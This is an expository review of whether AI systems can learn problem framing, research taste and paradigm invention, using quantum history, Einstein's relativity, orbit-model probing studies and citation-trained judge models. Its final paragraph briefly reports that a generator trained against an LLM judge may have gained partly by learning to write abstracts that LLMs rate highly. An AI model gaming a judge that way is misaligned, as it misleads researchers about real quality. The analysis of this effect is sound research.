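# Can AI Systems Learn to Frame Problems and Invent Paradigms, and Does the Gap Narrow with Scale?

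## What are problem framing and paradigm invention?

Problem framing means deciding what question to research, which quantities describe it and what would count as an answer. It comes before execution, which is the coding, calculating, proving and experimenting needed to answer the question. Paradigm invention is much rarer and means creating a conceptual framework that changes which questions people can ask and what they accept as an answer. AI systems have become strong at execution, but researchers disagree about whether these systems can also learn to frame problems and invent paradigms.

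In *Artificial intelligence for science*, the cognitive scientists Battleday and Gershman (2024) call execution the "easy problem" of science and framing the "hard problem". The easy problem can still take a great deal of engineering, as it did for their example, AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But its human designers had already chosen the input (a protein's sequence of amino acids), the output (a three-dimensional structure) and how to score the difference from the true structure. They had also reframed the problem. Biologists originally wanted to know how a protein chain moves, over time, into its folded shape, but the AlphaFold2 team asked only for the final shape, a question for which plenty of data existed.

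A framing has several parts, and a researcher can change any of them. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) lists six: the object of study, the scope, the scale, the conditions, the observables and the unresolved relation. If a drug works in one hospital but fails in another, a statistician may treat this as a failure of prediction, an epidemiologist may treat it as a question about causes, and a laboratory technician may suspect the blood test. Each framing leads to a different experiment. If nobody can run one of those experiments, it may be sensible to measure something else.

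Research taste is the ability to judge which questions, experiments or approaches are worth pursuing before the results are known. Good execution does not make up for a lack of taste. *FirstResearch* (2026) points out that a weak question can lead to a finished paper and still fail scientifically, because no observation would have counted against the hypothesis. Taste also involves judging a question's importance, which according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) is partly epistemic (how much uncertainty the answer would remove) and partly social. Most AI research agents skip these judgments, since they typically start work only after somebody has made the question explicit, as Yu and Qiu (2026) observe in *More Than Can Be Said*.

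### Kuhn's vocabulary

This sense of "paradigm" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he used the word in two ways. Broadly, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including theories, instruments, values and metaphysics. Narrowly, it is a model solution that others copy, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. Such a solution suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and sets the standard for judging the results. Normal science is the solving of these puzzles by people who have good reason to expect that familiar methods will work. An anomaly is a puzzle that resists solution. Scientists ignore anomalies or explain them away if they can, and a crisis begins only when so many troublesome ones accumulate that scientists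 lose confidence in the paradigm. A revolution follows if a rival framework replaces the old one. Kuhn held that no rule determines when scientists should switch frameworks or which new one they should choose.

Battleday and Gershman argue that normal science involves framing as well as execution, so framing is not limited to revolutions. Any first-year graduate student trying to work out what to study has run into the hard problem, and students regularly solve modest versions of it.

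### Five levels of judgement

Between a student's choice of topic and a scientific revolution lie several different abilities, which the word "framing" tends to blur. It helps to separate five levels:

1. Choosing the next step in a project whose question is settled.
2. Choosing between proposals that are already on the table.
3. Posing a new question.
4. Redescribing a problem in new variables.
5. Replacing a framework.

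Choosing steps and choosing proposals are matters of research taste. Posing and redescribing are problem framing, and replacing a framework is paradigm invention. Early quantum theory has examples of all five, spread over half a century and several people, though not in the order listed.

In 1859 the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff argued that black-body radiation was of a fundamental nature. A black body is an ideal object that absorbs all the light falling on it and glows in a way that depends only on its temperature. By the 1890s several physicists were studying how the energy of this glow divides among frequencies, and in 1896 Wilhelm Wien found a formula that fitted the measurements well:

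$$u = a\nu^3 e^{-b\nu/T}$$

Here $u$ is the energy density at frequency $\nu$, $T$ is the temperature, and $a$ and $b$ are constants found by experiment. Max Planck accepted this formula, Wien's law, but also wanted a rigorous derivation of it. According to the historian Helge Kragh in Physics World's *Max Planck* (2000), he thought a derivation would justify the second law of thermodynamics, which preoccupied him. Planck had posed a new question about a curve that already had a good formula, and fitting the data was no longer enough to answer it.

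His choices of the next step came later. In 1899 he found a derivation, and new measurements in Berlin then showed that Wien's law failed at low frequencies. Something in the derivation was wrong and Planck had to guess where. He settled on the entropy of a single oscillator (his idealised stand-in for matter that emits and absorbs radiation), revised the expression, and on 19 October 1900 presented a new law, which matched the low-frequency data as well:

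$$u = \frac{a\nu^3}{e^{b\nu/T}-1}$$

The revision was little better than an inspired guess, so in November Planck turned to Ludwig Boltzmann's method of counting arrangements, which he had long ignored. To have something to count, he divided the total energy $E$ of the oscillators into $P = E/\varepsilon$ equal elements of size $\varepsilon = h\nu$, where $h$ is now called Planck's constant. He later called the step "a purely formal assumption", and he published nothing on the subject between 1901 and 1906.

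Planck ignored the classical formula, which predicts that energy grows without limit at high frequencies. This prediction only became known as the "ultraviolet catastrophe" in 1911. Kragh calls it a myth that Planck was rescuing physics from this catastrophe, though the story appears in many textbooks. In the so-called Einstein test, a language model trained only on text from before a discovery has to make that discovery itself. If the prompt includes the textbook anomaly, it gives the model a framing that Planck did not have.

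The redescription in new variables was the work of Einstein (1905), in *On a Heuristic Point of View*. He set aside the question of how matter produces radiation and asked how the entropy $S$ of radiation depends on the volume it fills. Wien's law was still accurate at high frequencies, and from it he found that radiation of energy $E$ and frequency $\nu$, in a volume $v$ instead of $v_0$, has an entropy that differs by

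$$S - S_0 = \frac{E}{b\nu}\,\ln\frac{v}{v_0}$$

A gas follows a law of the same form. The probability that $n$ independent molecules are all in the smaller volume is $(v/v_0)^n$, so by Boltzmann's principle the entropy difference is $kn\ln(v/v_0)$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Setting this equal to the radiation's entropy difference gives $n = E/(kb\nu)$. The radiation therefore behaves as if it consisted of $n$ independent pieces, each with energy $kb\nu$, or $h\nu$ in modern notation.

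None of this needed a new measurement, but it raised the question of whether light also transfers its energy to matter in pieces, which the wave theory of light gave no reason to ask. If each piece goes to a single electron, the voltage needed to stop electrons escaping from an illuminated metal should rise linearly with the frequency of the light, with the same slope for every substance. Philipp Lenard's early experiments, which Einstein drew on, had not covered that relation, according to the 1965 translation *Einstein's Proposal of the Photon Concept*. Robert Millikan and others later confirmed it, as the translators note in their preface to Einstein's *Concerning an Heuristic Point of View*.

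Replacing the framework took longer, and no single person did it. In Kragh's account, Einstein alone saw early on that the discontinuity was essential. Planck accepted this in about 1908, largely under the influence of Hendrik Lorentz, and at the first Solvay conference in 1911 physicists recognised that their field was about to change. Even then, they did not think that quanta had anything to do with atomic structure. Niels Bohr made that connection in his theory two years later.

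Planck did worst at the remaining task, choosing between proposals. In 1913 he nominated Einstein for the Prussian Academy of Sciences. He believed in quanta of some kind by then, but he felt obliged to excuse Einstein's hypothesis of light quanta as a speculation that had "missed the target" (Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, *Too Much Speculation*, 2010). The nomination, signed by Planck, Nernst and colleagues (1913), adds that nobody can introduce real innovations, even in the most exact science, without sometimes taking a risk. At nearly the same time, Einstein wrote that Planck's attempts to do without light quanta seemed almost worthless to him.

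So one physicist asked a very fruitful question, chose his next steps very well, was slow to see what they implied and misjudged the best proposal in front of him. We can therefore learn little about one level by testing another. A model scored in 1913 on how closely its ranking of proposals matched that of eminent physicists would have gained points for rejecting light quanta.

Assigning a piece of work to a level can also be hard. Kuhn wrote a book about this episode, arguing that Planck did not introduce the quantum in 1900. Planck never clearly wrote in his 1900 and 1901 papers that a single oscillator can hold only whole multiples of $h\nu$, and he treated energy as continuous in his 1906 lectures. Historians had been arguing about this for over twenty years when *Planck, the quantum, and the historians* reviewed the debate. Jan Potters, who studied the reception of Kuhn's book, thinks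 most of the criticism is really about what a paradigm is. People who grade the ideas of AI systems will probably have similar trouble.

### Who framed the problem?

The five levels sort judgements by kind and leave open who made them. For that, the information theorists Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, offer a scale of three formulation levels, which they devised for AI-assisted results in their own field:

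- F-0, human-formulated: people give the AI system a problem specific enough that its task is to find a solution.
- F-1, AI-refined: people supply a domain, a broad objective or an initial question, and the AI system proposes a subproblem, conjecture or reformulation that materially changes the direction of the research.
- F-2, AI-originated: with only broad guidance on the field, the AI system identifies a question and gives a substantive account of why it is new and significant, before anyone selects it for further work.

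Whether a result counts as AI-originated depends on where the decisive formulation came from, not on the problem's age or difficulty. Tian and Narayanan also exclude cases where a system restates a human problem, generates a nearby variant of one or supplies a motivation afterwards. A claim of F-2 therefore needs good evidence of what people told the system, both at the start and along the way.

All 24 entries in Tian and Narayanan's table of recent results are F-0. One is an approximation of the capacity of the binary deletion channel, a standard model of a communication line that loses bits. The human author posed the question, and AI agents developed the arguments, ran the numerical checks, reviewed the proofs and drafted the paper. He has said that he did not fully understand the proof. Execution can therefore be almost entirely automatic even when a human frames the problem. Tian and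 Narayanan caution that their finding describes a sample and does not establish a limit on future systems. They also wonder whether authors would disclose an F-2 result if they had one.

The border between F-1 and F-2 is hard to draw in practice. For *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) built a system that chooses its own questions. Over 13 development runs, Fujimura changed the one or two sentences that told the system which area to work in, and these changes coincided with large shifts in the questions' topics. Even brief guidance may therefore supply much of the framing. An F-2 question can also be modest, since a system that thinks up its own small puzzle within normal science has posed a new question without coming any closer to replacing a framework.

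### "Human-level", "scale" and the two views

"Human-level" can mean as good as a competent researcher, who finds a worthwhile question every year or so, or as good as the rare scientist who founds a framework. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) applies the second standard when it observes that AI systems have made no paradigm-changing discovery comparable to the greatest in history. Almost every living scientist also falls short of that standard, and on Kuhn's reading so did Planck in 1900. An AI system could fall far short of Einstein and still frame problems as well as most working researchers.

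"Scale" is just as ambiguous. It can refer to the computation used to train a model, the amount of data, the amount of reinforcement learning (training that rewards the system for success), the computation the model uses for each answer, or the number of agents working on a problem. These inputs are not interchangeable. In one of Tian and Narayanan's cases, a search for error-correcting codes by Weindel and Heckel, sampling more candidate programs helped more than using the same resources for longer reasoning. A model's release date is not a measure of scale. Newer models tend to differ from older ones in several inputs at once, so when scores rise from release to release, we can't tell which input raised them.

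On the structural view, people must keep choosing the questions and making the frameworks because of how AI systems learn or what research is for, and more scale will make the systems better at execution without changing this.

On the narrowing view, problem framing and paradigm invention are capabilities like any others, and AI systems lag in them for now but lag less as scale grows.

Not everyone who stresses the gap holds the structural view. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns of a flood of incremental results from systems built to work within existing frameworks, but leaves open whether AI can make a conceptual leap. Battleday and Gershman say the algorithms of 2024 could not solve the hard problem, but they propose studying how scientists solve it and building agents that revise their own paradigms.

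## Can a system trained to reduce error leave the framework it learned?

A language model acquires most of its knowledge by predicting the next piece of text. When a prediction is inaccurate, training adjusts each of the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the error. If the error is already close to zero, the adjustments are too. An old framework often predicts very well until it is replaced, so a system that learns only from its errors would have nothing to push it towards a new one.

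### Einstein had almost no error to learn from

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, asks whether a large language model (LLM) with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity, his 1915 theory of gravity. The answer he gives is no. He starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case and gets a result, as when a computer runs a program on an input.
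- Induction takes many cases with their results and works out the rule.
- Abduction takes a surprising result and supplies a cause, or a new rule, that would explain it.

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, grants LLMs the first two. He thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein had by 1915. It might also have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. In 1913 they had nearly the right description of curved spacetime, but wrongly concluded that it did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak and static.

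He denies that a model could have produced the assumptions. Nobody can deduce an axiom, and he thinks nobody could have induced these either, because the data gave no reason to look for them. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in $10^9$ that a body's gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls on it) equals its inertial mass (how much it resists acceleration). The only known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan.

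This is a fair description of 1907, when Einstein began, but prediction error later helped him finish the theory. By the summer of 1915, one of his reasons for giving up his 1913 equations was that they failed to explain Mercury's orbit. That November he got the orbit right, a week before he had the final theory.

### A conflict that needs no new data

Einstein also had a problem that no measurement had revealed. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them at a single moment:

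$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

According to special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, observers in relative motion disagree about what counts as a single moment. If one observer assigns an event the time $t$ and the position $x$, another who moves at speed $v$ along $x$ assigns it the time

$$t' = \frac{t - vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Now take two events that are simultaneous for the first observer but a distance $\Delta x$ apart. For the second observer they are separated by

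$$\Delta t' = -\frac{v\,\Delta x/c^2}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

which is not zero. The two observers therefore disagree about where a planet is "when" the sun is in a given place, and they have different distances to put into Newton's formula. The law cannot hold in the same form for both of them, however well it fits the data.

Zahavy concedes that what drove Einstein was a conceptual inconsistency between Newton's action at a distance and the field theory of electromagnetism, and that an AI system could plausibly flag such a contradiction in the literature, much as it flags buggy code. He even counts proposing a field theory of gravity, modelled on Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, as a deduction. He insists only that finding a conflict is different from choosing the axioms that resolve it. That is true, but it changes the argument. If a contradiction can start the search, the lack of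 prediction error is no longer an obstacle, and the remaining claim is that LLMs cannot come up with the right axioms.

Developers can also train on signals other than prediction error. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for mathematics, learns by reinforcement from formal proofs, using a checker that can reject an invalid step without any data. Physics has no comparable checker for a whole theory, so such training would provide only part of what Einstein needed.

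Simplicity is another candidate. The minimum description length principle favours the theory $H$ that makes the total

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

as small as possible. The first term is the length of the theory, and the second is the length of whatever one must still write down to recover the data $D$. General relativity might do well on this score because it explains why the two kinds of mass are equal. Zahavy replies that a system in search of short descriptions might have preferred to add Vulcan. Einstein's route also ran uphill, since his 1913 draft had ten complicated equations where Newton had one. The reward for explaining the equality of the masses is small as well, because a Newtonian can simply state it in one short line.

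These are good objections to a system that takes only steps that bring immediate improvement, but they are weaker against one that develops many theories in parallel and compares them once they are finished. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports the economist Sendhil Mullainathan's view that people should judge AI systems by the simplicity and explanatory range of their theories as well as by predictive accuracy. These broader criteria would help to recognise a good theory, but something would still have to generate it.

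### Does the leap need a body?

Zahavy believes that Einstein generated his hypothesis through embodied simulation. In 1907 Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would see every dropped object hit the floor as if it had weight. Acceleration and gravity would feel the same, so Einstein supposed that they were the same. LLMs handle the language of physics without any such experience. Zahavy therefore looks to interactive world models, simulated environments where an agent can act and see what happens, for example by cutting an elevator's cable.

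But the physical content of this thought experiment is also available in symbols. A falling body obeys $m_i\ddot{x} = m_g g$, where $m_i$ and $m_g$ are its inertial and gravitational masses. If they are equal, then $\ddot{x} = g$ for every body. Measure position from a platform that falls too, so that $y = x - \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, and the acceleration becomes

$$\ddot{y} = g - g = 0$$

Everything on the platform floats, whatever it is made of. Einstein's leap was to treat this as a principle for all of physics, including light, and to infer that gravity bends light and slows clocks. He reported that words played little part in his thinking, and he may well have needed to imagine the sensation of floating. But how one person found the idea is weak evidence that there is no other way to find it.

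The more defensible claim is that bodily experience reduced the number of axioms Einstein had to consider. Zahavy extends this to other strong convictions, including Kepler's Neoplatonic belief that the sun is central. If such a belief can also narrow the choice of axioms, the requirement is a strong prior expectation about how the world should be, which need not come from the senses.

Zahavy says that the ARC-AGI benchmark already tests the ability to explain an observation once somebody has imagined it. Its grid puzzles require the solver to infer a hidden rule from two to five examples. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version of the benchmark. By Zahavy's account of what the puzzles measure, LLMs now make small abductive leaps. But the puzzles share a family of rules, and physics in 1907 provided no such family.

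He may be right about LLMs, but he expects other AI systems to make the leap eventually. His argument supports the structural view of text-based training, but it doesn't imply a permanent role for people.

### Who sets the objective?

Battleday and Gershman raise a different problem, which would remain even if the error were large. An optimiser can start only after somebody has framed the problem, as AlphaFold2's designers did. Optimising does not involve deciding whether the variables are wrong or whether the loss function (the measure of error) measures the wrong thing.

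One of their examples is STAHLp, a program from the 1980s that "discovered" oxygen. Its creators gave it two beliefs from the 1770s:

1. Mercury consists of calx of mercury (now mercury oxide) and phlogiston, the inflammable substance that chemists thought metals lost on heating.
2. Calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas.

Substituting one belief into the other gives calx of mercury on one side and calx of mercury, phlogiston and the gas on the other. The calx cancels, leaving phlogiston plus gas equal to nothing. The program detects the inconsistency, lists the possible repairs and chooses the one that disturbs the fewest other beliefs. That repair adds the gas, later called oxygen, to the mercury side of the first belief.

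Lavoisier did not start with this problem. Chemists in continental Europe did not think air could enter into chemical combinations, so their equations could not include a gas. They did not routinely measure the air around a reaction, and many believed that substances could dissipate into nothing, which would mean the equations did not have to balance. Lavoisier made air part of chemistry and compared the total weight before and after a reaction, setting up the test that the program's creators later built in.

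Battleday and Gershman think that scientists alternate between solving a problem and respecifying it, often because a theory proves inconsistent or seems able to explain more. Maxwell, for instance, modelled magnetism as a medium full of rotating vortices and noticed that neighbouring vortices would rub against each other. He put small idle wheels between them, as in a machine. The wheels also modelled electric current well, so he widened the problem to include it.

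*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fixed objective could go wrong today. A system searching for battery electrolytes might be rewarded when simulation and experiment agree. If a promising material performs much worse in the laboratory than in the simulation, the system may discard it. A researcher might instead suspect that the simulation is wrong, and learn something about how ions move.

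The weak point in this argument is the word "fixed", because a high-level goal can stay fixed while everything beneath it changes. Battleday and Gershman themselves say that science has a clear high-level objective, which is to account for more data. STAHLp could not write down a new kind of variable, but an LLM can propose variables, define a loss function and write the code to optimise it. Battleday and Gershman accept that natural language captures some of the structure of scientific concepts, and they expect multimodal models to be able to work with pictures like Maxwell's.

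Their remaining doubt is whether an LLM can sustain the kind of revision that Lavoisier carried out over many experiments. It can revise its account of a problem within a conversation, but its weights normally don't change after training. Deciding which revised objective is better is also a judgement of taste, for which there may be no verifiable reward.

### Same predictions, different concepts

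Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* applies a similar argument to vocabulary. Most machine-learning systems minimise prediction error on a dataset whose inputs and labels people defined in advance, so they get better at describing the world in terms they already have. In the mid-nineteenth century, the physician William Farr found that cholera deaths in London correlated with low elevation. He blamed noxious vapours in low places, but the low districts were also closer to the contaminated Thames. A model trained on Farr's records could have predicted deaths better than he did without arriving at the idea that contaminated water spread the disease.

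Anyone who had only Farr's records would face the same limit. They would need to collect different data or borrow an idea, such as the physician John Snow's argument, in print by 1849, that cholera spread through water. An LLM trained on the writing of the period could have drawn on both Farr's records and Snow's argument. Asimov Press also points out that Darwin took ideas from geology and economics, and broad training data should help an LLM borrow in this way.

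The way a programmer represents a subject can make a system look more inventive than it is. In the late 1970s, Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician reportedly rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, but many of its concepts were already implicit in how he had written mathematics into the program.

Special relativity is a harder case to answer. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether, the supposed medium that carries light, and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it. Einstein dropped the ether. Asimov Press notes that both theories at first explained the known data about equally well. If a loss depends only on predictions, two theories that make the same predictions get the same loss, whatever concepts they contain. Which one a system ends up with depends on its inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to settle on when several fit the data.

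### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in a model of planetary orbits. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million sequences of positions, each from a solar system with up to ten planets. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, to predict the next position. The model had 109 million parameters, and the training set contained 20 billion tokens (the units they split the data into). The model's predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

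To find out whether the model had also learned something like Newton's concept of force, they proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained the model further on orbits labelled with the true strength of the gravitational force, so that it now predicted forces.
2. They collected its predictions for other orbits, where it had seen the force at only two points.
3. They ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces the predictions from the two masses and the distance.

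A model that treated orbits as Newton did would yield $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$. Instead, the search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance, and another was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$.

As a control, Vafa and colleagues repeated the procedure with a simple predictor that looked up the two most similar known cases. They gave it the true masses, positions and velocities, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law all five times, so the method works when the predictions are good. It is safer to conclude that the transformer had no consistent law of gravity than that it contained five strange ones, because symbolic regression returns some formula even for erratic predictions.

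张 mentions an apparent follow-up from July 2026, in which Mullainathan and colleagues gave an orbital-mechanics model several simulated planetary systems and got a different wrong law for each. Mullainathan also co-wrote the July 2025 paper, and the description matches it so closely that the year may be a mistake, so it would be unwise to count this as a replication.

In their reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to the way the original model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the model represented neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones, and it never fully learned which were close together. Without a good map of space, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

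Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding some noise so that small errors would not build up. They also varied the context length, which is how many past positions the model can use. In Newtonian mechanics two positions are enough for a short time step $\Delta t$:

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + \vec{a}(\vec{r}_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

Here $\vec{a}$ is the acceleration due to gravity. They then checked how well a linear function of the network's internal activity could predict the forces in Newton's theory and the ellipse parameters in Kepler's.

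| Context length | Forces ($R^2$) | Ellipse parameters ($R^2$) | Long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

So a transformer can represent Newtonian forces, and the first experiment does not show that the architecture rules this out. But the result also supports part of the structural argument, because lower error did not lead to Newton's theory. With the longer context, the model predicted better but learned Kepler's geometry. The researchers got forces by restricting the model to two positions, which they knew to do because they knew Newton's theory. They also had to know which quantities to look for. Finding a force in a network's activity is also a weaker test than asking the network to use forces in a new task, as Vafa and colleagues did.

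The orbit-model result shows that near-perfect prediction does not guarantee the right concepts, which is useful to know about a model of any size. It tells us much less about what a frontier model can do, because such a model has read about physics, goes through reinforcement learning, and can write and run a symbolic regression itself. Vafa and colleagues also did not report a series of larger orbit models, so we can't tell whether the problem shrinks with scale.

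The paper also includes a small test of three LLMs from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions and ten force values, and had to fill in the missing values. The prompt did not say that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor, although the models had certainly read about Newton's law, and an inverse-square formula with a single constant would have fitted every missing value within a system. This suggests that a model can have a concept and fail to apply it. The test cannot show whether an LLM would invent the concept, which is one reason researchers build historical-cutoff models.

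### More scale or different training?

Bisht and colleagues accept that AI systems are already useful collaborators. They argue, however, that the obstacles to autonomous discovery come from how developers train and deploy models, and that scale alone will not remove them. They limit this argument to the natural sciences. In mathematics, a proof assistant can return a detailed error within seconds, whereas an attempt to synthesise a material can take months and its result still needs interpretation.

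Part of their case is that journals mostly publish successes and conclusions, leaving out failed attempts and much of the know-how of the laboratory. Papers therefore give a model few examples of how to abandon a hypothesis, and training on more papers of the same sort would not help. They also worry that a model might reject results that contradict the literature. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which accepted theory ruled out for crystals. They think a statistical model would probably have rejected it, though many of Shechtman's fellow scientists also rejected it for years.

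They also blame preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters like, which may favour the consensus. To look for signs of this effect, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four providers about 100 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses to extend each one. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 being identical. On the materials papers, answers from different providers scored 0.64 on average, not far below the 0.72 for repeated answers from the same model. Ten hypotheses from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models contained only 3.6.

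Asking several models is evidently a poor way to get varied answers, but it is less clear that preference training is the cause. All the models had read the same paper, so their answers were bound to overlap, and we would need the same figures for human researchers to know whether the overlap is unusual. Comparing each model with its own version from before preference training would be a more direct test. Bisht and colleagues claim only that the result is consistent with their explanation.

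Their evidence against scale is weaker. They cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. The underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold (the tools, memory and prompts around the model) for 1.5%. This is a good reason not to expect much from better scaffolds. But if the underlying model matters so much, a better one might well help, as the narrowing view predicts.

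The disagreement also depends on what "scale" includes. Bisht and colleagues propose training models on records of failed experiments, using scientific simulators to supply rewards, and changing preference training so that it preserves diverse answers. They would also give agents a lasting record of their beliefs that experiments can update. Training a larger model on the same mixture of data would include none of these changes. But if scale includes data and reinforcement learning, some of these proposals are ways of scaling up, and developers could adopt them without putting people back in charge of choosing the questions. In a small precedent, Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a model on data that included unpublished failed attempts to make new materials, and it chose reaction conditions more successfully than experienced chemists did.

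## Can a sense of which questions matter be learned when nothing checks it?

A failed attempt to make a material is useful training data because it is clearly labeled as a failure. Research questions rarely come with such a clear label. Some defenders of the structural view argue that research taste will lag behind execution because developers have so little basis for rewarding it.

### Why taste is hard to reward

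In reinforcement learning a model makes several attempts at a problem, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. One common method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each reward with those of the other attempts:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. The model improves only if the rewards track quality. The training-signal argument goes as follows:

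1. A model can practise mathematics and programming millions of times, because fast automatic checks supply a verifiable reward.
2. The worth of a research question becomes clear only after somebody has worked on it and others have built on the result, which can take years.
3. Researchers seldom publish their failed directions, and they never find out what the questions they turned down would have led to.
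4. Taste therefore has much less to learn from than execution, and more reinforcement learning of the usual kind will not close the gap.

In a blog post on scientific taste, the consultant Jason Steiner argues that the reward must come either from the real world, which is slow, or from a judge who already has the taste that developers are trying to create.

Some evidence supports the third step. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, gave 26 LLMs the puzzle and background from recent preprints, withheld the authors' hypotheses, and asked for new ones. Every model proposed null hypotheses (claims that there is no effect or relationship) less often than the human authors did. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of published negative results, which Bisht and colleagues also worry about. This explanation is plausible,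 but they did not test it by training a model on unpublished failures.

Anyone who makes this argument also has to explain how people acquire taste, since people get the same slow feedback. *Subjectifying Objectivity* (2020), an interview study of theorists working on quantum gravity, links their tastes to standards inherited from mid-twentieth-century particle physics. These theorists have had almost no experiments to correct them, so they must have learned much of their taste from other physicists. An AI system might be able to do the same. Its taste might not be good, but nobody can check whether the theorists' taste is good either.

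### Citations as a reward

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, treat citations as the scientific community's judgment of a paper. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints published up to 2024. Papers in a pair share a subfield and have similar dates, and the more-cited one leads by at least eight citations and at least 30% of its own total. Physics papers make up 83% of the pairs.

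They then trained a model, Scientific Judge, to read the two titles and abstracts, reason about them and name the paper with more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This avoids the delay because the citations have already accumulated. A full pass over the pairs, with eight attempts at each, gives 5.8 million rewards.

The main test has 1,000 new pairs with wider gaps, of at least 32 citations and 50%. The judge sees each pair in both orders and must be right both times, so a coin would score 25%. Tong and colleagues trained five sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, and also tested them on papers from 2025:

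| Parameters | Before training | After training | After training, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.3% | 61.9% | 66.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.0% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| 7 billion | 50.2% | 76.6% | 68.8% |
| 14 billion | 58.2% | 79.9% | 72.5% |
| 32 billion | 63.5% | 81.5% | 73.9% |

Larger models make better judges, although the benefit shrinks as they grow. The smallest model's huge gain is partly an artefact. Its initial score of 5.3% was far worse than chance, which suggests that it mostly picked whichever paper came first (or second) and that part of its gain came from learning to ignore the order. More data also helped, with each doubling adding roughly the same number of points.

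Training raised the score of the best judge, built on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, and a one-point difference on 1,000 pairs could easily be chance. So a frontier model can already guess citations about as well as the trained judge, though it may have read about some of the more famous papers.

The Qwen3 judge scored 83.1% on papers from 2025 and 81.4% on only those that appeared after its base model's release, so memorization alone does not explain its accuracy. Transfer between fields is less consistent. When Tong and colleagues trained the same model only on computer science, its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% after training on all fields. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, the judge trained on all fields improved by 5.6 points, or nine pairs, to 70.6%.

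These results are good evidence that a model can learn what researchers will cite. It is less clear that they concern long-term impact, which is how Tong and colleagues define the target:

$$I(p) = \lim_{N\to\infty}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[c_t(p)]$$

Here $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations that paper $p$ receives in year $t$. The sum runs over all future years, so a paper that everyone ignores for forty years can still outscore others. But the labels for the 2025 papers use citations counted on 22 July 2026, when the oldest of those papers was less than 19 months old, so the test measures early popularity.

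Some of the other tests are ambiguous in the same way. The judge's gains persisted when both papers had an author in common, so it had not simply learned to favour certain people or institutions. It also predicted which paper had the higher Altmetric score, a measure of attention in the news and on social media, with 86.3% accuracy. Tong and colleagues count this as evidence that its judgement generalises, but a judge that had learned to spot fashionable topics would probably do well too.

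### Training an idea generator against the judge

Tong and colleagues next used a 4-billion-parameter judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that reads a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up. The model writes eight ideas for each paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other. Each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

Three LLMs then voted on whether the trained model's ideas would earn more citations than those of the same model before training. The 30-billion-parameter version won 81.5% of the time. However, a version trained against an ordinary LLM judge, which had never learned from citations, won 73.0%. Without any improvement, each would have won about half the time, so roughly three quarters of the gain came from training against an LLM judge, whether or not it had learned from citations. Some of this may be real improvement, and some may come from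 learning to write abstracts that LLMs rate highly.

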